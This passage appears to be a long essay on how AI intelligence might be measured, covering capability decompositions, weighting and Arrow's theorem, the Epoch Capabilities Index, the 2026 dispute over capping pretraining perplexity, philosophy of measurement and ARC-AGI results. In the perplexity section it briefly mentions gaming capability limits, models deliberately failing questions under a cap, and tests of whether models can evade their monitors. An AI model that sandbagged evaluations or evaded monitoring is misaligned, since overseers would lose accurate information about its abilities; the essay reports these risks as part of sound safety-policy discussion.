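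DeepMind's framework gives the most attention to creating goals. It includes "goal setting and maintenance" under executive functions, and coming up with new scientific hypotheses and experiments under problem solving. But it doesn't separate setting an instrumental goal from adopting a new final one. Burnell and colleagues also leave creativity off their list of faculties, because it is hard to judge the quality of something entirely new. Created goals are hard to score for the same reason. In the agent profiles, autonomy covers choosing steps towards a goal without guidance, which isn't the same as choosing the goal.

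None of the lists includes self-replication. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest with a separate definition of "self-sustaining AI", which can run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so they evidently don't consider this ability part of general intelligence.

In both decompositions, efficiency appears only as speed. Burnell and colleagues keep speed outside their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it as much weight as reasoning. Neither list includes monetary cost or energy use, so a system that costs a thousand dollars per answer could have the same profile as one that costs a cent.

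### Replacing intelligence with generality

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains success (realism). The paper argues that only generality is needed.

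One paper defines a model's generality as its average performance on tasks drawn from an environment, meaning a set of possible tasks with a probability for each. The calculation does not involve any hidden ability. As evidence against intelligence tests, the paper shows that models rank differently on ARC-AGI's puzzles than on LMArena, which measures which answers people prefer.

They are right that an average can be useful even if no single ability lies behind it. The ranking evidence is weaker, since people may prefer an answer for its friendly tone, and the factor studies found that many other benchmarks agree closely. Somebody also has to choose the environment, and the average depends on that choice. A model that scores 0.9 at programming and 0.5 at translation averages 0.70 if half the tasks are programming, but 0.54 if only a tenth are. Legg and Hutter had the same difficulty with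 the weights in their formula. The choice of tasks would also determine how much each of the four aspects counts. Replication, for instance, would matter only if some tasks involved copying.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that two models can have the same average and very different strengths, so they also look at how success changes with difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and let m be the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. Their measure is

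generality = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh

The integral measures how widely the model's successes are spread around m. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 5, and another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. The first has a generality score of about 0.31 and the second about 0.15. The first model's higher score seems reasonable, because it never fails a task that is easier than one it solves.

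But a model can also get a high score by being weak. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The weaker model is rated about 32 times as general, although the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can and more. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models with about the same overall ability, which a tester has to measure separately.

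## Combining aspects into one scale

A tester who has measured several aspects of intelligence well still needs a rule for comparing two systems' sets of scores before she can say which system is more intelligent overall. The safest rule leaves many pairs of systems unranked, and any rule that ranks every pair depends on choices that people can reasonably dispute.

### Dominance

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every aspect and better on at least one. The dominant system ranks higher no matter how much weight people give each aspect. For example, Mike Tyson is stronger than Scott Alexander's grandmother, whichever aspects of strength people think matter most.

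Dominance, where one system is ahead of another on every aspect, becomes rarer as the number of aspects grows. If the aspects are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two systems is ahead on all k aspects is 2 × (1/2)^k. This is 50% for two aspects, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. Splitting intelligence into more aspects therefore leaves fewer pairs of systems that can be compared without weights.

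Systems are easier to rank when the aspects are positively correlated, because one system is then more likely to score higher than another on all of them. If two aspects both follow a bell curve and have correlation r, one system scores higher on both in a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs, with the angle in radians. At r = 0.64, the average correlation Kearns found between language-model tasks, the share is about 72%.

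Dominance is less likely between close rivals, which are often the systems people most want to compare. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Neither model dominates, so a mathematician and a programmer could disagree about which is better without either being wrong.

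### Weights

When each of two systems beats the other on some aspect, the tester can rank them by multiplying each score by a weight for that aspect and adding up the results. Here are three imaginary systems with scores out of 100.

| System | Completing goals | Creating goals | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 90 |

Any of the three can come first.

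| Weights, in the same order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.3 | 60 | 66.7 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 74 | 64 | 60 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 54 | 68 | 64 |

Equal weights are not neutral, because the ranking they produce depends on the units. If the tester had marked creating goals out of 300 instead of 100 and then added the marks, B would have come first with 340.

Adding the marks is also a choice, and it can change which system ranks higher. A system with marks of 100, 100 and 0 averages 66.7, which beats a system with 60 on all three aspects. If the tester instead multiplies the three marks and takes the cube root, the first system scores 0 and the second still scores 60. Multiplying makes sense if a system that lacks any one aspect is useless, as a car without brakes would be.

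Even so, people can agree on some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights. In the example, A scores higher than B whenever creating goals counts for less than a third of the total, so people who accept that limit can rank A above B even if they disagree about how to weight the other two aspects. Pairs whose order still depends on the disputed weights are incomparable, at least until someone gives a reason to narrow the range of weights. Being incomparable is different from being equal, because a small improvement would break a tie. If A and C were equal, one extra mark would put A ahead, but one mark would not change the mind of someone who cares mostly about efficiency.

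### A cycle among three systems

The tester might try to avoid weights by counting aspects. The same three systems come in these orders:

- Completing goals: A, B, C
- Creating goals: B, C, A
- Efficiency: C, A, B

A is better than B at completing goals and is more efficient. B is better than C at completing and creating goals. C is better than A at creating goals and is more efficient. So if "more intelligent" means better on most aspects, A is more intelligent than B, B is more intelligent than C, and C is more intelligent than A. No scale can represent this, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must also be higher than C's.

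The same problem arises in elections, with voters in place of aspects. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that changing the voting rule doesn't remove it. Applied to intelligence, his theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings on two or more aspects into an overall ranking of three or more systems. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
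- A system that is ahead on every aspect is ahead overall.
- The overall order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each aspect, and not on any third system.
- No single aspect decides every comparison.
- The result ranks every pair and contains no cycles.

The philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden have used this kind of reasoning to study adjectives with several dimensions, and Hedden and Jacob Nebel have extended it to multidimensional concepts in general. The theorem would be a problem for a scale of intelligence if we had to keep every condition, but we can drop any of them if we accept some drawbacks.

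A tester who drops the requirement to rank every pair can use dominance, which meets all the other conditions. She could instead rank by one aspect alone. If she picks completing goals, the order is A, B, C, but then she has little reason to measure the other aspects.

She could also let a third system affect how two others compare. Suppose each system gets two points for coming first on an aspect, one for second and none for third. A, B and C then have three points each. If C drops out and the points are one for first and none for second, A has two points and B has one, so A is now ahead although neither has changed. That is odd if the scale is meant to measure something inside A and B, though it might be acceptable in a competition.

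Giving up the first condition means assuming that the troublesome combinations of rankings won't occur. If the systems ranked in the same order on every aspect, there would be no conflict to resolve. The assumption is safer for people than for machines because people's scores on different tests are positively correlated, but these correlations only make conflicts rarer and don't rule them out.

The most useful way out is to question the assumption that the rule may use only rankings. A ranking shows that A beats B at completing goals, but not whether by 20 marks or by one. Weighted averages use the size of the gaps and never produce a cycle. However, they require the tester to decide how many marks on one aspect are worth a mark on another, which may not be possible for every aspect. She can count a replicator's copies, but judges comparing two research questions may only be able to say which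 is better. Hedden and Nebel argue that an overall comparison can still make sense for concepts like intelligence, whose dimensions have different kinds of scale.

### Realism and pluralism

Choosing weights would be much less controversial if the aspects were all signs of one underlying thing, the way thermometer readings are signs of temperature. The tester could then give more weight to the more accurate measures, and finding the weights would be a scientific problem.

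Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view intelligence realism. Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that we can meaningfully rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes that make sense only in their own surroundings, so comparing the intelligence of very different systems is impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a continuum and think researchers often lean towards one end without noticing.

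Pluralists use the example of an ant in a featureless desert, which keeps track of the direction and distance it has walked and uses this to head straight home. In a forest full of obstacles, this method would work terribly and navigating by landmarks would work much better. Pluralists conclude that no method is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose on the ant.

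Realists and pluralists can also draw different conclusions from the same results. When larger language models do better on many tests, a realist sees progress towards general intelligence, while a pluralist sees improvement on those particular tests. When a model fails at something easy, a realist is more likely to blame engineering, while a pluralist is more likely to see a fundamental difference between the model and a person.

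Full pluralism seems too strong. If a robot got home faster than the ant in both the desert and the forest, it would be strange to insist that nobody could compare their navigation. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that pluralism has the same problem as Bruiger's standard of survival, since it makes every surviving species intelligent.

Realism has a different weakness, which is that a scale can be useful even if no single process underlies it, as a price index is. But the compilers of a price index have to decide how much weight to give bread, and anyone who builds a scale of intelligence without assuming realism has to decide how much weight to give each aspect.

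### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think no one can make such decisions well enough to justify a single scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they criticise the "linear model", on which AI progresses from narrow skills through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They call an intelligence familiar if its strengths and weaknesses resemble ours and strange if they don't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman ability in others, and surprising mistakes even where it excels.

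Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no principled way to weight the goals and environments. They argue that if someone listed every type of mental task, weighted each one and calculated that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about equally plausible would always give a very different number.

They also object to using people as the standard. We can't detect electric fields in water, calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads or dodge softballs while hovering. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by such tasks, and they think it is similarly unfair for us to enter a self-driving car in a chess tournament and call it stupid for losing.

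This is a strong argument against taking a score of 3.56 seriously, but it doesn't show that every comparison is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". That comparison holds for nearly any choice of weights, just as A beats B in the example for a wide range of weights. Their argument is most convincing for systems that are close overall but have very different strengths.

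If AI is strange, a model's failure at something a child can do isn't enough to show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and a very high score on an IQ test doesn't show that the model can do the other things that people with high IQs usually can.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI nevertheless publishes a single score for AI models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Lee used to compare Astra and Fable. The index makes it possible to compare models even though good models soon score nearly 100% on any one benchmark, and models from different years have often never been run on the same benchmark.

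Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

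This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, so each model's capability equals its benchmark's difficulty. A third model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 20 points more capable than the old one.

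Epoch AI doesn't know the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so it estimates them and the capabilities together from all the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its result. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The ratio of two scores is therefore not meaningful, so a model with a score of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130.

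Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that differences between scores are meaningful, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point rise always multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 for WeirdML. This depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale without changing the order of the models.

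The most important assumption is that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case", but they adopted it to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked fairly well. The predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and the index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

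The errors followed a pattern, though. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies were aiming for different strengths. A single number can't show such differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

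Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand, but its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If it added twenty more mathematics benchmarks, Astra's lead over Fable would probably grow. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to be informative. The index can also break Arrow's condition about third systems, because new results may slightly change the scores of models whose own data haven't changed. Like most lists of AI abilities, the index covers completing goals but largely leaves out creating them.

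### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 two leading AI companies publicly disagreed about which single number to watch. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted a measure that companies could share and use in safety standards.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 1 divided by this, or 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, so lower is better for both.

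Developers first pretrain a model by training it to predict a huge amount of text. Later they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so the best way to follow progress is to measure how well models predict. He suggested that companies agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

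He also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Two days later, in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it.

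It is unclear whether intelligence also accelerated sevenfold. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Anyone who used both would say that GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The post attributes the discrepancy to what perplexity leaves out, since nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining. It adds that differences in how models divide text into pieces can change the score. It also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact of the measurement.

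### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's losses. He praised loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to basing a limit on it because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

As his main evidence, Faisal (2026) compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

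| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

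The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, but they can be checked against other estimates. Ho and colleagues had published capabilities of 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.09 for GPT-4.5, 2.28 for o1 and 2.51 for o3 on an earlier scale. If that scale is converted so that the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, these become about 129, 137, 141 and 147. The models are in the same order as in Anthropic's version, and their scores are within about two points of Anthropic's.

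So loss alone can't rank finished models by capability. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. He also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

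The figures are a weaker objection to using loss as one source of evidence among several. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by at most 0.002, so they could hardly have explained any difference in capability. To find out how much loss matters, we need to compare models whose losses vary more.

### Ivanov's estimate

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variance in scores.

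Scores rose by 6.9 points a year with loss held fixed (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so improvement at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

This partly supports both sides. Kaplan is right that models improve a lot without predicting text any better, but better prediction seems to explain much of the remaining improvement. Ivanov also measured perplexity on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and his main result hardly changed, which makes OpenAI's use of code less worrying.

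Ivanov isn't sure his estimate applies to the leading companies, especially if they adopted a cap. His models come from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. If developers could improve only later training, they would probably put more effort into it, and scores at a fixed loss might rise faster than 6.9 points a year.

### Several limits instead of one scale

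A company that must keep a number below a limit has a reason to game it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case. A model that never uses the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if a company stops training its models to predict the next piece of text and trains them on something else.

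The Epoch index has a similar weakness. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Under a cap, a company might instead want its model to fail some of the questions.

Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on perplexity as one part of a larger set of rules. They note that Pachocki himself listed the neglect of later training as a problem with his proposal. He also listed the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a clear link between perplexity and what models can do, and the unknown lowest value that perplexity can reach. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily solve the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same text.

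Kaplan's alternative also has several parts. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants companies to track a capability score taken once all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies to check the results.

Neither proposal requires combining its measurements into one score, because a company can set a separate limit for each measurement. Suppose the rules forbid a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 145. GPT-4.5 would break the first rule and o3 the second, and the auditors would not have to decide which model is more intelligent.

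## Measuring an aspect before it is clearly defined

Auditors can set limits on a model's loss or index score because each has an exact formula. There is no such formula for creating goals, and people use the phrase for three different abilities. Someone designing a test for it needs a definition to check the test against, but to write a good definition she needs to know which abilities go together, which she can learn only by testing.

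If people could measure only what they can define, a large part of AI research would be ruled out. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, as with "harmlessness". So about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

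Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Another team of reviewers might get somewhat different percentages, because in the 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Without an agreed definition of reasoning, a benchmark can still show which models solve its problems, but claims about reasoning in general are hard to justify from its scores.

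### How people measured temperature without a definition

People built thermometers for about 250 years before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature, as Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Temperature measurement began with sensation, since anyone can feel that a fire is hotter than snow. Around 1600, Galileo and others made thermoscopes, glass tubes in which air or liquid expands as it warms. A thermoscope has no numbers, so it shows only whether one thing is hotter than another. People trusted it because it agreed with their senses in the clear cases, but they soon began using it to correct their senses. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives the same reading next to either hand.

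To put numbers on a thermoscope, instrument makers needed fixed points, meaning things that are always equally hot. Early proposals included melting butter and the human body. Boiling water looked better, because a thermoscope reached nearly the same mark in it every time. Makers could check this without knowing what heat is, as long as the thermoscope was consistent. But in the 1770s Jean-André De Luc found that water without dissolved air could get much hotter than usual before it boiled. The steam above the water was steadier, and a committee of the Royal Society recommended using that instead.

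The next problem was how to space the degrees between the fixed points. Suppose a maker marks 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, then divides the tube between them into equal parts. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. You would already have to know the temperature to find out which liquid expands evenly with it.

Water was easy to reject because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so a water thermometer's reading would fall as the temperature rose. To choose among the rest, the French physicist Victor Regnault checked in the 1840s whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. This comparison required no theory of heat and gave a good reason to prefer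 air, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly.

The theory came last, in the middle of the nineteenth century, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. Air thermometers were nearly right by this definition, and scientists could use the theory to correct them. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People start with an imperfect standard and use it to build a better one, which they then use to correct the first.

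So measurement can sometimes begin before there is a definition, but it doesn't always lead to one. Phrenologists measured skulls carefully in the nineteenth century and never arrived at a better account of character. Whether measuring intelligence will lead to a clearer definition, as it did for temperature, depends on whether intelligence has the features that helped with temperature.

| What helped with temperature | Closest counterpart for intelligence |
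|---|---|
| Clear cases that everyone ranks the same way | An adult and a toddler, but fewer cases among very different systems |
| Fixed points | None |
| Measuring an object barely changes it | Practice and training can change scores a lot |
| Instruments that agree with one another | Tests correlate well in people, and in the language models tested so far |
| A theory connecting it to other quantities | None that researchers agree on |

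The biggest difference from measuring temperature may be that intelligence tests have no fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. IQ testers set the average score at 100, but that is the average of whichever group they used to set the scale. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, by Joseph Chen, notes that performance on the tests has risen by 5 to 25 points per generation, and that many scholars doubt that intelligence rose so much. If they are right, a score of 100 meant something different in 1950. A person also improves with practice, and a language model may have seen the questions in training, whereas water's boiling point doesn't depend on whether it has been boiled before.

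### Letting the test define the term

In a 1923 essay, Edwin Boring responded to this circularity by defining intelligence as what the tests test. He admitted that the definition was narrow and meant it as a starting point. As Chen quotes him, it stands only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend" it.

The physicist Percy Bridgman went further in 1927, holding that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. We measure a room with a ruler and the distance to a star with light, so on this view "length" is strictly the name of two concepts.

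This makes it completely clear what a score means, but every new test then creates a new concept. If psychologists replace questions they think are bad in an intelligence test, they can't say that the new version measures intelligence better, because it measures something else. They can't even say that the old questions were bad, because the old test's answer key defined which answers were intelligent, including any misprinted ones.

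Bridgman's view is still a useful warning. We have a good reason to use one word for the results of a ruler and a beam of light where they give the same distance, but we don't yet have that reason for two procedures that nobody has compared.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a new operational definition called intelligence density, which is

log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the length in bits of its program and data. A multiplication table with 100 entries of about 7 bits each has a density of 6.64/700, or about 0.009. A single logic gate, which has two possible outputs and takes about 4 bits to describe, has a density of 0.25, or 26 times as much.

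Choi judges systems by how their density changes as the problems get bigger, and so doesn't conclude that the gate is cleverer than the table. To handle longer numbers, a table needs more entries and an adding circuit needs more parts. A short program can add numbers of any length, so its density grows without limit, and Choi says that only the program *knows* addition. This neatly separates memorising answers from having a general method.

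Intelligence density is less convincing as a measure of intelligence. Choi compares it to temperature because every physical system has some amount of each. But people accepted the thermoscope as a measure of heat because its readings matched their sense that fire is hot and snow is cold. A program that can only add has unlimited intelligence density in its domain, yet hardly anyone would call it intelligent. The formula measures something, but calling that intelligence requires a further argument.

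### Replacing the word with a better one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a less drastic approach called explication, in which a scientist replaces a vague everyday term with an exact one. He gave four criteria for judging whether the new term is satisfactory, rather than whether it is true.

- Similarity means that the new term applies in most cases where people used the old one, although considerable differences are allowed.
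- Exactness means that there are explicit rules for using it.
- Fruitfulness means that it helps scientists to state many general laws.
- Simplicity matters least, and mainly helps to choose between terms that do equally well on the other three.

Carnap's example was the word "fish", which people once also applied to whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower term that leaves out mammals. The new term departs from the old usage but is more fruitful, because the animals it covers have much more in common.

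Chen uses the four criteria to judge six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that allows fair comparisons between people and AI. Chen's verdicts on the first five are roughly as follows.

| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test scores | Poor, since it excludes infants and animals | Good | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor |
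| Solving complex problems | Mixed | Poor, since "complex" is vague | Doubtful | Very good |
| Maximising reward | Poor | Mixed | Poor for comparing people with AI | Very good |
| Adapting to environments | Poor, since it includes microbes | Potentially high | Limited, since nobody can test every environment | Very good |
| Learning efficiently | Poor | Doubtful | Satisfactory | Weak |

The sixth definition is the ability to predict, which Chen likes best but considers incomplete, because it doesn't explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and the ability to benefit from those predictions.

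The table makes each definition's tradeoffs easy to see, but someone else could fill it in differently. For example, Chen objects that learning efficiency would make human intelligence decline with age, because children learn faster than adults. Fluid intelligence does decline with age, so this result may not be so strange. Chen also objects to the problem-solving definition by imagining a man inside a robot with superhuman strength, who can solve more problems than before but is no more intelligent. The robot would also help him benefit from his predictions, so the objection seems to apply to Chen's own definition unless that definition excludes physical strength.

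A bigger difficulty is that nobody can judge fruitfulness in advance. Carnap himself mentioned psychological quantities that researchers had defined by exact tests and later dropped because they found no laws connecting the quantities to anything else. The researchers had to measure these quantities before they could learn that the definitions were poor, so explication doesn't avoid the circle.

Carnap thought that people arguing about probability were talking about two things: how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. No single exact term could replace both, so he gave them separate names. "Creating goals" needs to be split in the same way, because one definition that covered deriving instrumental goals, finding problems and adopting final goals would probably be too loose to test.

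### Revising the test and the theory together

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They accepted that defining a construct and measuring it depend on each other, and tried to make use of this. A researcher starts with a rough theory and a rough test, and uses the theory to predict the test's results. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that if a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed.

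Suppose a doctor theorizes that cycling improves fitness, which she measures by how far her patients can run in twelve minutes. Her patients cycle for three months but don't run any further. Perhaps the running test misses the kind of fitness that cycling builds, or cycling doesn't improve fitness, or the patients didn't actually cycle. She can check their cycling diaries and add a second test, such as measuring their heart rates as they climb stairs. If their heart rates have fallen, she has some reason to revise the running test. If their heart rates haven't changed and reliable diaries show that they cycled, she should doubt the theory.

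This is much like what happened with temperature, and it seems better than the alternatives. Unlike Boring's definition, it allows a test to be wrong. It also lets us apply Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness before a mature science exists.

The main objection to this method is that it gives researchers too much freedom. When a result doesn't match her prediction, the doctor can blame either her running test or her theory, whichever she likes less. The physicists who studied heat had less of this freedom, because they made numerical predictions that could be checked with many different instruments. A theory that predicts only that creating goals should be "somewhat related" to completing them fits almost any correlation. The method works best when researchers state precise predictions in advance and say which results would make them give up the test.

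### Defining an aspect after seeing the results

A tester who defines an aspect after seeing the results can go wrong even if she is honest. Suppose systems A and B take ten tests that might all measure creating goals, and A wins four and B wins six. If A's developer then looks at the tests and decides that only the four A won really involve creating goals, A wins by four to nothing.

Luck alone can produce a test that favors A. If A and B are equally good, and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a significant advantage for A, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who then chooses that test may sincerely believe it was the best one all along.

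People can also change the standard after seeing the results. Many people treated chess as a sign of intelligence until computers became good at it, and then said that chess only took calculation. A company might instead lower the standard by promising a model that finds new research problems and then, when the model turns out to be good only at choosing experiments, announcing that this is what it meant by creativity.

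In the worst case, no result could count against a claim about an aspect. Someone who is sure that a model has its own goals might say that it shows them when it refuses a task, and that when it accepts the task, it has adopted the tester's goal as its own. Both results fit the claim, so the test can't show whether it is true.

A tester can sometimes justify changing a definition after seeing the results. For example, psychologists had a good reason to discount memory scores that people reached only after hundreds of hours of practice, and that reason applies to anyone who has practised that much. To check a change, the tester can ask whether she would have made it if the other system had scored higher. She can't be certain of her answer, so she should also try the new definition on fresh results.

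### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are a good case for judging such changes because ARC Prize has published three versions and its reasons for each. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. A puzzle takes people roughly 30 seconds in the first version and 300 in the second. The third consists of simple games without instructions.

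| Version | Released | An early AI result | A recent AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (competition winner, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (all leading models at launch) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the software (December 2026) |

Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the tests, as saying that scores on the first version took four years to rise from 0% to 5%. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on the third version in July, four months after that version's launch. The Decoder warns that third-version scores aren't comparable with earlier ones because they depend on how many actions a system takes as well as whether it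 succeeds.

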